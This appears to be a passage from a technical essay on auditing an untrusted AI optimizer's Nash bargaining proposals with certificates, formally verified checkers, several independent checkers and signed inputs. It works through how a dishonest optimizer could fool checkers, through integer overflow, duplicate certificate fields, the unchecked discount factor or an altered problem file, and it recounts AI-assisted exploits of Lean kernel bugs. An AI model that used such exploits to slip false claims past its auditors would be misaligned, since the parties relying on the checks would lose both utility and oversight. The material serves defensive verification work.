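The checker for the Nash bargaining solution fits on a page, but a short program can still be wrong. For example, a programmer might forget the preliminary test that the discount factor γ is below 1. Suppose γ is 1 in the original three-policy problem, and an added action called idle pays nothing and leads back to Start. Idling forever is worth 0 to each party, less than the 2 that each would get without an agreement, but a dishonest optimizer can propose it and claim that it is worth 1,000 to each. The checker tests this value against the equation U(Start) = 0 + U(Start), which holds for every number. The weights are then 1/998, V(Start) = 2,000/998 satisfies every inequality, and the checker accepts idling as the Nash bargaining solution.

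Testing could easily miss this mistake, because the checker gives the right verdict in every test with γ = 0.9. Trying to prove the checker sound would expose it. The proof requires γ^t to shrink to zero, so it fails as long as the program allows γ = 1.

### The theorem, the proof and the program

To verify a checker, a programmer first writes definitions in the language of a proof assistant: what a Markov decision process is, what a policy is, and what a policy is worth to each party. The checker itself goes in as a mathematical function. Then comes the theorem. For the Nash checker it would be:

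> For every problem file, policy π and certificate, if the checker accepts, then no policy that leaves every party at or above its disagreement point has a product of gains more than (1 + ε/n)^n times the product under π.

A test covers one input, but the theorem covers all of them, including certificates that someone designed to fool the program.

The kernel checks each of the many small steps in the proof. A code generator then translates the function into an ordinary programming language, and a compiler turns the result into a program that B can run.

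A checker is easier to prove correct than an optimizer because it consists of a few loops that multiply, add and compare. A proof about an optimizer has to show that its search always ends at the best answer, whatever heuristics it uses, and programmers may have to redo the proof after every change. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee et al., 2025) lists four sources of error in programs that analyse Markov decision processes: programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in outside solvers. A sound checker rejects a wrong answer from any of these sources, without a proof about the program that produced it.

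Researchers have verified some solvers too. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* proves several standard methods correct in Isabelle, including value iteration and policy iteration, and shows that the resulting programs can solve non-trivial problems. But these are textbook algorithms with known correctness proofs, and nobody has a comparable proof for an optimizer built on a neural network.

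### A verified checker for Markov decision processes

Chatterjee and colleagues built the published checker most similar to the bargaining checker. It certifies bounds on the highest or lowest probability that a policy can have of reaching a set of target states, and on the highest or lowest expected reward it can collect on the way.

For an upper bound, the certificate gives a number x(s) for each state. The checker recomputes each state's number from those of its successors, using the best or worst action as the claim requires. If no number increases, all are valid upper bounds. In the paper's opening example, a state s has two actions. One leads with probability 1/3 each to the target, back to s, or to a state from which a policy can avoid the target forever. The other leads straight to the target. The claim is that some policy keeps the probability of reaching the target from s at or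 below 1/2. The checker computes 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2 for the first action and 1 for the second. The smaller result does not exceed 1/2, so the claim passes.

Lower bounds are harder to check, for the same reason that idling caused the faulty checker's error. A state whose only action leads back to itself never reaches the target, yet the equation for its probability of doing so is x = x, which a false value of 1 satisfies. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number for each state, a rank, which bounds its distance to the target. Every state outside the target must have a rank at least 1 higher than that of some successor, and a certificate may give a state a positive probability only if its rank is finite. The looping state is its own only successor, so its rank must be infinite and the checker rejects the false value.

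They proved all their certificates sound in Isabelle, along with the standard results on which the proofs depend. Isabelle's code generator then produced a checker in the programming language Standard ML. The checker computes with exact fractions.

To test the certificates, they modified Storm, the established analysis program, and ran it on 447 benchmark problems, limiting each run to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Upper and lower bounds had to agree to within about one part in a million.

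| Method in Storm | Valid certificates | Invalid certificates | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Ordinary floating-point interval iteration | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration with safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration with safe rounding and slight smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Interval iteration tightens an upper and a lower bound on the answer at the same time. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic it produced more invalid certificates than valid ones. The answers may still have been close, since a violation in the last digit is enough to fail an exact check. Safe rounding always rounds in the direction that keeps a bound valid, and smoothing makes each step smaller so that rounding is less likely to reverse it. An honest optimizer has to plan for exact checking, because certificates copied straight from a fast numerical solver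 may well fail.

Between them, exact policy iteration and the method in the last row certified 396 of the 447 problems, as measured by Storm's own exact check. When Chatterjee and colleagues added the verified checker to exact policy iteration, more runs exceeded the time or memory limit, and the total time for the others roughly doubled. The verified checker took a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds on models with up to about a million. Much of that time went into parsing, which converts a file's text into data the program can use. Producing certificates limited model size more than checking them did. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states but timed out for most models with more than ten million.

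The proof covers only part of the path from model to verdict. People write such models in compact modelling languages, and Storm expands the description into a table of states and transitions. This expansion, the export of the table and the certificate, and the parsing of both are all unverified. In the variant of the running example where settling later gives 7 each, waiting is better than the lottery worth (6, 6). If the expansion dropped the action "wait", the lottery would be the true Nash solution of the remaining table, and even a perfectly verified checker would accept it.

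### Linear programs and models too large to list

A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum, subject to linear conditions. Finding the lottery over P, Q and R with the largest total utility is a small example. As with Farkas' lemma, the certificate is a set of multipliers for the conditions.

In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (AAAI 2025), Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified a checker for such certificates in Isabelle. An unverified solver finds the solution and the multipliers, and the verified program checks them. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz considered using an existing verified solver instead, but it would have been slower.

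The checker is part of a larger verified program for models whose states are combinations of simpler facts. In one test, each machine in a network was either working or broken, so 19 machines gave 524,288 states. With those 19 machines arranged in a ring, the linear program had 79,978 constraints and 45,253 variables. The whole computation took 92 seconds, 30 of them in the unverified solver. With the machines arranged in a star, the verified program handled 40 machines, or about 1.1 trillion states, in 45 seconds.

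It can do this because it never lists the states. It approximates the value of a state by a sum of simple functions, each depending on only a few machines, and finds the largest error by eliminating one machine at a time. This partly solves the problem that a table of V can be too long to store, but the guarantee is looser. When the method converges, the estimated values can differ from the best achievable ones by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error, or 18 times that error at γ = 0.9. Parties who relied on it for a bargain would have to accept a correspondingly larger tolerance.

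The project took about 20,000 lines of Isabelle, two thirds of which deal with generating runnable code rather than with the mathematics. The formalization also exposed gaps in the 2003 description of the algorithm. One definition omitted a dependence on the default action, and the description did not cover how to keep variables from different parts of the linear program distinct.

The verified program treats the solver as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. This assumption matters more when the solver is dishonest. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz note that a solver that returned different outputs for the same input could in theory cause inconsistencies. The problem does not arise in their case, because their program never compares two solutions and their solver is deterministic. An auditor can avoid it by having the optimizer deliver a finished certificate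 file, which the checker reads without calling the optimizer.

### Proof logs for discrete choices

When the parties forbid lotteries, the short certificate may not exist, and the optimizer has to supply a log of its reasoning instead. Cheung and colleagues designed a log format called VIPR for integer programs. Its original checker has no machine-checked proof of correctness.

Verified checkers are more common for problems in which every variable is true or false. According to *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), competitions between solvers for these problems require a machine-readable proof for any result that no solution exists. The programs that check these proofs are small enough to verify formally.

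VeriPB checks logs about pseudo-Boolean problems, in which each variable is 0 or 1 and the conditions are linear inequalities. CakePB is its verified counterpart, proved sound in the proof assistant HOL4. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) describes a workflow in which the solver writes a log, VeriPB fills in details that the solver left out, and CakePB checks the completed log. Errors in the solver or VeriPB do not endanger the result, because CakePB accepts only what it can confirm.

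A checker of this kind can still accept a valid proof about an incorrectly encoded problem. Suppose A and B may choose only P, Q or R. An encoder translates their problem into pseudo-Boolean form, using variables p, q and r, exactly one of which must be 1. The product of gains becomes 0p + 12q + 9r. If the encoder leaves out Q by mistake, a valid log can prove that no encoded choice has a product above 9. B would then conclude that R is the best policy, although Q has a product of 12.

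CakePB's developers closed this gap by verifying encoders as well. For MaxSAT problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many weighted conditions as possible, their verified front end reads the original file and translates it. If the check succeeds, the problems in the original files, before and after simplification, have the same optimal value. Other verified encoders do the same for graph problems.

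This approach is also fast. *PBLean* (2026), which imports the same kind of log into Lean, compares itself with CakePB, a standalone program, on a problem about a graph with 101 points. CakePB took less than a second, and PBLean took about 200 seconds. But PBLean produces a theorem inside Lean that can serve as a step in a longer proof. This might be useful for a bargaining audit, which has to combine an optimality result with further reasoning about gains and disagreement points. A party that only needs a verdict would be better off with CakePB.

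### What verification leaves in the trusted base

Even with a complete proof, B has to rely on several things that the theorem does not cover.

| Still trusted | An error that could mislead B |
|---|---|
| Theorem statement | The theorem compares the proposal with P, Q and R but not with lotteries |
| Parser | The program reads a different disagreement point from the one in the file |
| Code generator and compiler | The compiled program skips a comparison that the proof assumes |
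| Runtime and libraries | A fault in the arithmetic library makes a false inequality come out true |
| Operating system and hardware | A memory error changes the verdict |
| Proof assistant | The kernel accepts an invalid proof, a risk that several independent kernels can reduce |

Some projects reduce the number of components the user has to trust. The CakeML tools used for CakePB extend the proof to the executable program, so the user does not have to trust an ordinary compiler. With Isabelle's export to Standard ML or Scala, the user must still trust both the code generator and the compiler.

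The theorem statement deserves the most attention, because a proof can't fix a statement that guarantees too little. The careless checker compares the even split, worth (7, 5), only with P, Q and R. It is true, and could be proved, that if this checker accepts, none of those three policies has a larger product. But even if the checker were verified down to the machine code, it would still accept the even split. B, or an expert B trusts, therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are far shorter than the proof.

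The parser is the next concern, because the optimizer writes part of its input. A random hardware fault is unlikely to favour a dishonest optimizer, but such an optimizer might deliberately write a malformed certificate file to exploit a parsing bug. The safest course is to use a very simple file format and include the parser in the proof.

### The cost of proofs after AI

Until recently, the main reason not to verify software was the work it took. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, has eight times as many lines of proof as of compiler code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). At that ratio, a 200-line checker would need 1,600 lines of proof, which is manageable for an expert but not for most parties.

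AI has made formal proofs about software much more practical to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the formal methods company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Proving a one-page checker sound is a much smaller task.

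Nobody has to read the 180 million lines. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. An untrusted AI system can therefore write the proof that a checker is sound, just as an untrusted optimizer can write the certificate. In principle, the same system could write both, as long as it does not also choose the theorem.

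The October proofs are narrower than a soundness proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they concern whether 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal test, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Such a proof would help with the parser, where a memory error could let a hostile file take control. But it would not show that a checker rejects false claims, since a program that accepts every proposal can also run without crashing. A soundness proof requires a statement of what acceptance means, which is different for every kind of claim.

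### What a bargaining checker would need

None of these verified checkers tests a bargaining solution. Chatterjee and colleagues' checker handles a single reward or target, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's handles a single linear objective, and CakePB handles constraints on variables that are 0 or 1. Baier and colleagues' certificates for several objectives come closer, at least to a test of Pareto optimality, but *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* mentions no verified checker for them.

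An auditor could still use an existing checker for most of the work. Once the weights w_i are fixed, the parties' rewards combine into one weighted reward, and a discount of 0.9 becomes a 10% chance of stopping after each step. If no weighted reward is negative, the Nash claim requires an upper bound on one expected total, which the checker by Chatterjee and colleagues can confirm. The checker's models attach rewards to states, so each action needs its own state. In the two-state example, the certificate is 3 for Start, 3.25 for Later and 2.925 for the state representing waiting, the same numbers as before. The ranks are 2 for the two decision states and 1 for the action states. To confirm what the proposal is worth to A and to B, the auditor would fix the policy, which leaves one action in each state, and run the checker once for each party.

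The auditor would have to write a small program around the checker, and errors in it could go unnoticed. Suppose the program used weights of 1/J_i without subtracting the disagreement point. With d = (2, 2), it would accept the right answer, (6, 6), because the two parties have the same fallback. With d = (4, 2), the Nash solution is (7, 5), but the program would still accept (6, 6), and A would lose one unit of utility.

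The proof of a verified bargaining checker would cover these steps too. Its definitions would need a reward function for each party, the disagreement point, the tolerance, and policies that can randomize. Chatterjee and colleagues define only policies that neither randomize nor remember the past, which is enough for a single objective but excludes the lottery worth (6, 6). The proof would have to show that the numbers U_i are the policy's true values, that V is an upper bound on the weighted total of every rival policy, and that this bound implies a bound on the product of gains, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The Isabelle library behind *Formally Verified Solution Methods* already covers the theory of discounted rewards, and the last step is standard mathematics.

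For discrete choices, a verified encoder is still missing. With three policies, a programmer can compute each product of gains in advance and give each policy its own variable, but with 20 states and four actions, this would take 1.1 trillion variables. The encoder would instead need variables for the action in each state, and the product of gains is not a linear function of those variables. Someone would have to find a linear encoding and prove that it has the same best policies as the original problem.

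## Several independently written checkers

Nobody has yet published a verified bargaining checker. But the test for the Nash bargaining solution fits on a page, so A and B can each write or commission their own checker and adopt a policy only if both programs accept its certificate. A false certificate would then have to pass both checks. B has to trust only a programmer B chose, and the parties don't have to agree on whose program to use.

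B should still rely mainly on B's own checker. If the optimizer falsely presents the even split, worth (7, 5), as the Nash bargaining solution, A gains one unit of utility and has little reason to look hard for the error.

### Two checkers with a shared mistake

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a false certificate with probability p = 1/1,000. If they fail independently, both accept it with probability p², or one in a million. A third such checker would reduce this to one in a billion.

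Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures come from a mistake that both programmers made. That mistake alone makes both checkers fail with probability 0.1 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the probability if their failures were independent. In general, if each checker fails with probability p and a share c of those failures has a common cause, both fail with probability of about cp + (1 − c)²p². Adding checkers shrinks only the second term, so ten checkers that all contain the shared mistake still accept one false certificate in 10,000.

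Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it also affects machinery. One aircraft had three copies of a part for safety, but it crashed because a single vibration mode disabled all three. Knight and Leveson give this example in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

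### The 1986 experiment

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the task with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, producing 241 true-or-false results per input. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them and left the same ones behind. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

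Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding, because cosines barely change near 0 and 180 degrees. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Neither mistake came from the specification. Exact fractions would prevent the first kind of mistake in a bargaining checker, but its programmers could overlook a case just as easily.

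Supporters of the method, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and former students, objected that the programs were written in a casual classroom process and tested too little. In their six-program study, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. In Knight and Leveson's data, programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 redundant programs, also found that both related and unrelated errors can cause coincident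 failures.

The reply also shows that extra programs still helped. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001%. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, rather than the several hundred expected from independent failures.

A missile system follows the majority of its programs because it has to decide even when they disagree. Parties to a bargain can require all their checkers to agree, which is much safer. In the 1986 experiment, no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so a rule requiring all 27 to agree would not have accepted a single wrong result in a million tests. But those inputs were random, and nobody searched for inputs that would make all 27 fail.

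### Bugs in Lean's kernels

Proof assistants offer better evidence on deliberate attacks. Lean's official kernel is a C++ program, and users can export a proof and recheck it with other kernels, including Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, written in Lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) explains that ordinary testing is not enough because soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

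In July 2026, AI models began to find such bugs. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that, according to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof.

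In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traced this to two unrelated bugs. When the official kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped some parameters before checking them. Nanoda checked those parameters but did not verify a name in another kind of expression. In the false proof, the parameters that the official kernel dropped contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the official one, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

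Lean4lean would not have caught the bug, because Carneiro had copied it while porting the official kernel's handling of these definitions. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". Porting a checker to another language protects against faults in the old language's compiler, but any faults in the copied logic remain.

Nanoda's independence did help soon afterwards. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel, and found several. According to de Moura, Nanoda caught all of them. A second postmortem, about the search for soundness bugs, followed on August 24.

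### Verified kernels and the Kernel Arena

In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a Lean development with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory is itself consistent.

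The proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, producing con-ron and a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes but share their logic by design, because the proof covers it. Parties with a verified bargaining checker could likewise put their effort into a second compiler and arithmetic library instead of a second algorithm.

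The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs kernels on shared tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. A checker may decline a test, and crashes and timeouts count as declining.

| Kernel | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Official (C++) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 |
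| nanoda (Rust) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 |
| lean4lean (Lean) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 |
| con-leche (Lean) | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 |
| con-ron (Rust) | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 |
| nanoclo-fortran (Fortran) | 91 / 6 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 |

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. These errors overlap, as they did in 1986. Six of the nine checkers accepted the same invalid proof, though between them they are written in five programming languages (Rust, C++, Lean, Fortran and Vow). Con-leche and con-ron declined the same nine tests, as one would expect of programs that share an algorithm.

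A perfect score in the Arena is weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs, because the tests are public and developers can correct a checker until it passes them all. The July exploit entered the test suite only after the official kernel had accepted it.

### An optimizer that looks for bugs

A failure rate is an average over some set of inputs, but the optimizer chooses which certificate the checkers see. If it finds one false certificate that passes, it can submit that one, however low the failure rate is.

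Suppose B's checker stores the numerator and denominator of each fraction as 64-bit integers. These can hold numbers up to about 9.22 quintillion, and in many programming languages a larger result wraps around to a negative number. An honest certificate with short fractions would never trigger this, but the optimizer could use it to pass off the even split in the original three-policy problem. A correct checker rejects that certificate at action Q, because V(Start) is 46/15, which is less than Q's weighted reward of 52/15. But the optimizer can write 46/15 with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by 12.5 quadrillion. To compare this fraction with 52/15, B's checker cross-multiplies and should get 8.625 quintillion for V(Start) and 9.75 quintillion for Q. The second number exceeds the limit and wraps around to about −8.7 quintillion, so the checker treats Q's reward as smaller and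 accepts the certificate.

A's checker might have a different bug. When a certificate gives V(Start) twice, the checker uses the first value in the inequalities for the actions and the last value in the final comparison. The optimizer could then list 52/15 first and the oversized version of 46/15 second. A's checker would accept because 52/15 is large enough for every action and 46/15 is small enough for the final comparison. B's checker keeps only the last value and would accept because of the overflow. The same file would pass both checkers through unrelated bugs, as the Collatz disproof did.

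Suppose each of two checkers accepts one false certificate in a billion. If their failures are independent, an optimizer that tries complete certificates at random needs about 10^18 attempts to fool both. But if it can exploit each checker's bug in a separate part of the file, it can search for the two exploits one at a time and then combine them. That takes about two billion attempts, because the attempts for each checker are added rather than multiplied. An optimizer that can read the checkers' code may need far fewer.

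There is little evidence so far that AI systems exploit bugs in proof checkers unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reported a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernels and other proof assistants during the year, but had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. AI systems clearly can exploit such bugs, though, so an audit that doesn't trust the optimizer should not rely on it to avoid them.

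The parties can make such a search harder by keeping their checkers away from the optimizer, or by commissioning one more checker after the optimizer has delivered its certificate. The optimizer cannot test a file against a program that does not exist yet, although it can still try to exploit common mistakes. The parties should also limit resubmissions, because the optimizer learns something about what the checkers test from each rejection.

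### What separate checkers still share

The checkers of A and B have to read the same problem file and certificate, so they share at least a format. That format should contain as few ready-made conclusions as possible. If it included a field for the parties' weights, and both checkers used that field instead of computing w_i = 1/(J_i − d_i), the optimizer could enter equal weights, which prove only Pareto optimality, and both checkers would accept the even split as the Nash solution. For the same reason, the Lean kernel described on the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* page works out certain facts again instead of trusting the fields in the export file.

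A strict format also closes loopholes for every checker. If the format allows each value only once and requires fractions in lowest terms with a limited number of digits, a checker can reject the certificate in the last example before any comparison begins. Each checker must enforce these rules itself. Some people suggested restricting the Lean programming features that had let Kumar send a malformed definition directly to the kernel. De Moura disagreed because an attacker can bypass those features, so the kernel must reject bad input itself.

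If both checkers use the same parser or the same library for exact fractions, a bug in that shared code can affect both, even if the rest was written independently. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a bug in its basic function for cutting up text. The bug was not in the kernel's logic, but a fault in such a basic function could affect any checker that relies on it. Knight and Leveson's programmers also shared a library function for comparing decimal numbers, and the cosine mistake caused failures because that function limited the precision.

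A shared description can do as much damage as shared code. Suppose both programmers work from the same one-page listing of the checker, and the requirement that the discount factor γ be below 1 appears only in an accompanying sentence. If both copy the listing and skip the sentence, both checkers will accept the false claim that idling forever is worth 1,000 to each party. It would be safer for one of them to rederive the inequality from the definition of the Nash bargaining solution.

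Shared tests have the same weakness. Timothy Shimeall and Nancy Leveson studied eight versions of a program and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused coincident failures. Leveson and Knight suggest in their reply that testers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers. Each party should therefore write some tests of its own and keep them private until every checker is finished.

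AI has removed the main practical obstacle to separate checkers, the cost of writing the same program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to produce many versions from one specification. But if A and B use the same model, their checkers may share the same errors. Changing the programming language or the instructions may not prevent this. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that make versions fail on the same inputs. Using models from different developers, or one model and one human programmer, is probably better. Neither party should accept a checker written by the optimizer.

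### How much shortness helps

The bargaining checker is far smaller than a proof assistant's kernel. In *Trusted codebase size*, a discussion started by Dvořák (2025), Floris van Doorn roughly estimated the official Lean kernel at 20,000 lines and the separate ones at 6,000 to 8,000. A bargaining checker might need 200 lines plus a library for large numbers. Its job is also much simpler, because it only does arithmetic on tables of fractions. A kernel has to handle definitions, functions and types that refer to one another, and the July bugs arose in the code that does this.

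A short checker should therefore have fewer bugs, but being short does not make its failures independent of those of other checkers. The programs in the 1986 experiment were only a few hundred lines long, and the overflow bug can occur in a single line. A short checker also relies on a theorem that it does not prove. If the parties prove that theorem in Lean, they still need a kernel to check the proof, but only once for each version of the checker, so it is practical to use every kernel available.

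### When checkers disagree

The parties should adopt a policy only if every checker accepts the certificate. A checker that crashes, times out or declines has not accepted it. Some safety systems follow the same rule. Knight and Leveson describe two separate programs that controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. If the programs gave different results, the signals turned red.

Stopping leaves both parties worse off, because without an agreement A and B get (2, 2) instead of (6, 6). Adding checkers increases the number of false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 1% of valid certificates, independently of the others, five checkers will block about 5% of them. The dissenting checker may well be the one that is wrong. In the Arena, lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs, including a large development about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that the official kernel and nanoda both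 accepted.

When checkers disagree about a bargaining certificate, the parties can redo by hand the line at which a checker stopped. If that line is false, as the one for action Q is when the optimizer proposes the even split, the certificate fails, even if ten other checkers accepted it. A vote would be the wrong way to settle the disagreement, because a majority may share a mistake. Checking the line by hand also protects A if B rejects the certificate in bad faith, because B has to point to a line that is false.

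If the line is correct, the checker that rejected it has a bug. Its owner should repair it and run it again from the beginning, because it stopped before reaching the remaining lines. If the line is false, every checker that accepted it needs repair. According to a presentation by Lean, disagreement between kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone".

Repairs help only if the parties install them. After the Collatz disproof, Lean's developers used the release notes to urge anyone who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The parties should keep every checker current and store the problem file, policy and certificate, so that they can repeat the audit whenever someone fixes a bug. They also need to agree in advance on what happens if a repaired checker rejects a policy that is already running.

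## Tying the certificate to each party's utilities and disagreement point

Several independent checkers can all accept the wrong policy, even if none of them has a bug, because they all read the same problem file. If someone alters that file after the parties submit their utilities, the optimizer can correctly solve the altered problem and produce a valid certificate for it.

### Valid certificates for the wrong problem

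In the original three-policy problem, suppose someone changes B's entry in the disagreement point from 2 to 4, so that d = (2, 4). The parties' utilities still add up to at most 12, so their gains now add up to at most 6. The product of the gains is largest at (5, 7), where it is 3 × 3 = 9. The test for the Nash bargaining solution is therefore (v_A − 2)/3 + (v_B − 4)/3 ≤ 2, which simplifies to v_A + v_B ≤ 12.

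The same inequality certified (6, 6). Both points are Pareto-optimal and lie on the same line, and only the disagreement point decides between them. A loses one unit of utility from the change but cannot detect the error by checking A's own numbers, which are correct. The error is in B's disagreement utility, and B gains from it. With the true d, the gains at (5, 7) are 3 and 5, so P scores 8/3 + 0/5, or about 2.67, and the certificate fails.

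Someone could instead delete policy Q from the world model, which leaves every party's numbers intact. With only P and R left, the Nash solution picks P with probability 1/5 and R with probability 4/5, a lottery worth 6 to A and 4.4 to B. The gains are 4 and 2.4, so P scores 8/4 + 0/2.4 = 2 and R scores 3/4 + 3/2.4 = 2, both exactly at the limit of 2. A still gets 6 and notices nothing, but B gets 1.6 less than before. If B puts Q back, Q scores 2/4 + 6/2.4 = 3, which exceeds the limit.

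In the May 2026 thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann writes that someone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that it "actually pertains to the system in question". The parties to a bargain therefore need to be able to trace every step from each party's preferences to the deployed system's actions.

### Three checks from verifiable voting

Voting systems need a similar chain. A voter who sees only the final count cannot tell whether a machine changed or dropped a vote. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (Gat, 2026) describes the usual solution as three checks. A vote is cast as intended if the voter's receipt correctly encodes the choice. It is recorded as cast if the ballot appears unaltered on a public bulletin board. It is tallied as recorded if the announced result is the correct count of the ballots on the board.

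An optimality certificate covers only the last of these checks, because it shows that the policy follows from the problem file. The parties have to add the other two.

Officials have tried such designs in binding elections, including a vote for mayor and city council in Takoma Park, Maryland, and the 2014 state elections in Victoria, Australia (Ali and Murray, *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, 2016). Electronic voting as a whole has a worse record, since researchers routinely break emerging systems (*Secrecy and Verifiability*, 2026). Much of the difficulty comes from keeping each vote secret, so parties willing to publish their utilities can use a simpler version of the same checks.

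### From preferences to a signed entry

The parties first need a fixed format that specifies each number's units, sign, discount factor, and time span. Suppose B would receive 0.2 per step forever without an agreement. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. If B mistakenly enters 0.2 instead of 2, the Nash solution moves to (6.9, 5.1) and B loses 0.9. If the format assumes the process stops after ten steps, the same income is worth only about 1.3.

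A wrong sign can do more damage. Suppose B measures costs, and P, Q and R cost it 8, 2 and 5. The file should list these as utilities of 2, 8 and 5. If it lists the unconverted costs instead, with a fallback of 2, P appears to be the best policy for both parties and its certificate is valid, even though P gives B no gain over the fallback.

The format must also allow only one way to write each problem, because changing a single character changes the fingerprints described below. If one program writes 1/2 and another writes 2/4, their fingerprints will differ although the problem is the same. It is more dangerous for different problems to have the same fingerprint. This can happen if a program joins numbers without separators, since the utilities 1 and 12 become 112, and so do 11 and 2.

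Each party then signs its entry. The signer uses a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *A Study of Mechanisms for End-to-End Verifiable Online Voting* (Moser, Müller and colleagues, 2024) puts the overhead at only 64 bytes and about a third of a millisecond. The optimizer can still write a 4 where B submitted a 2, but it cannot sign the 4 for B. If B did sign a 4, A at least knows that B submitted it.

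B's keys should come from a source the optimizer's operator does not control. Moser and colleagues give the same advice for elections, where an outside provider of electronic identities can stop a corrupt registration office from adding ballots in voters' names.

B should sign its numbers together with its name, the name and version of the bargain, and a fingerprint of the world model. If B signed only the numbers, someone could swap the labels of P and Q in the world model, and B's signed table would still be genuine but would give a utility of 8 to the policy that B values at 2. Stakeholders' preference models also need updating whenever the world model beneath them changes, which is why Dalrymple's early draft includes version control for preferences.

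### Checking the device that signs

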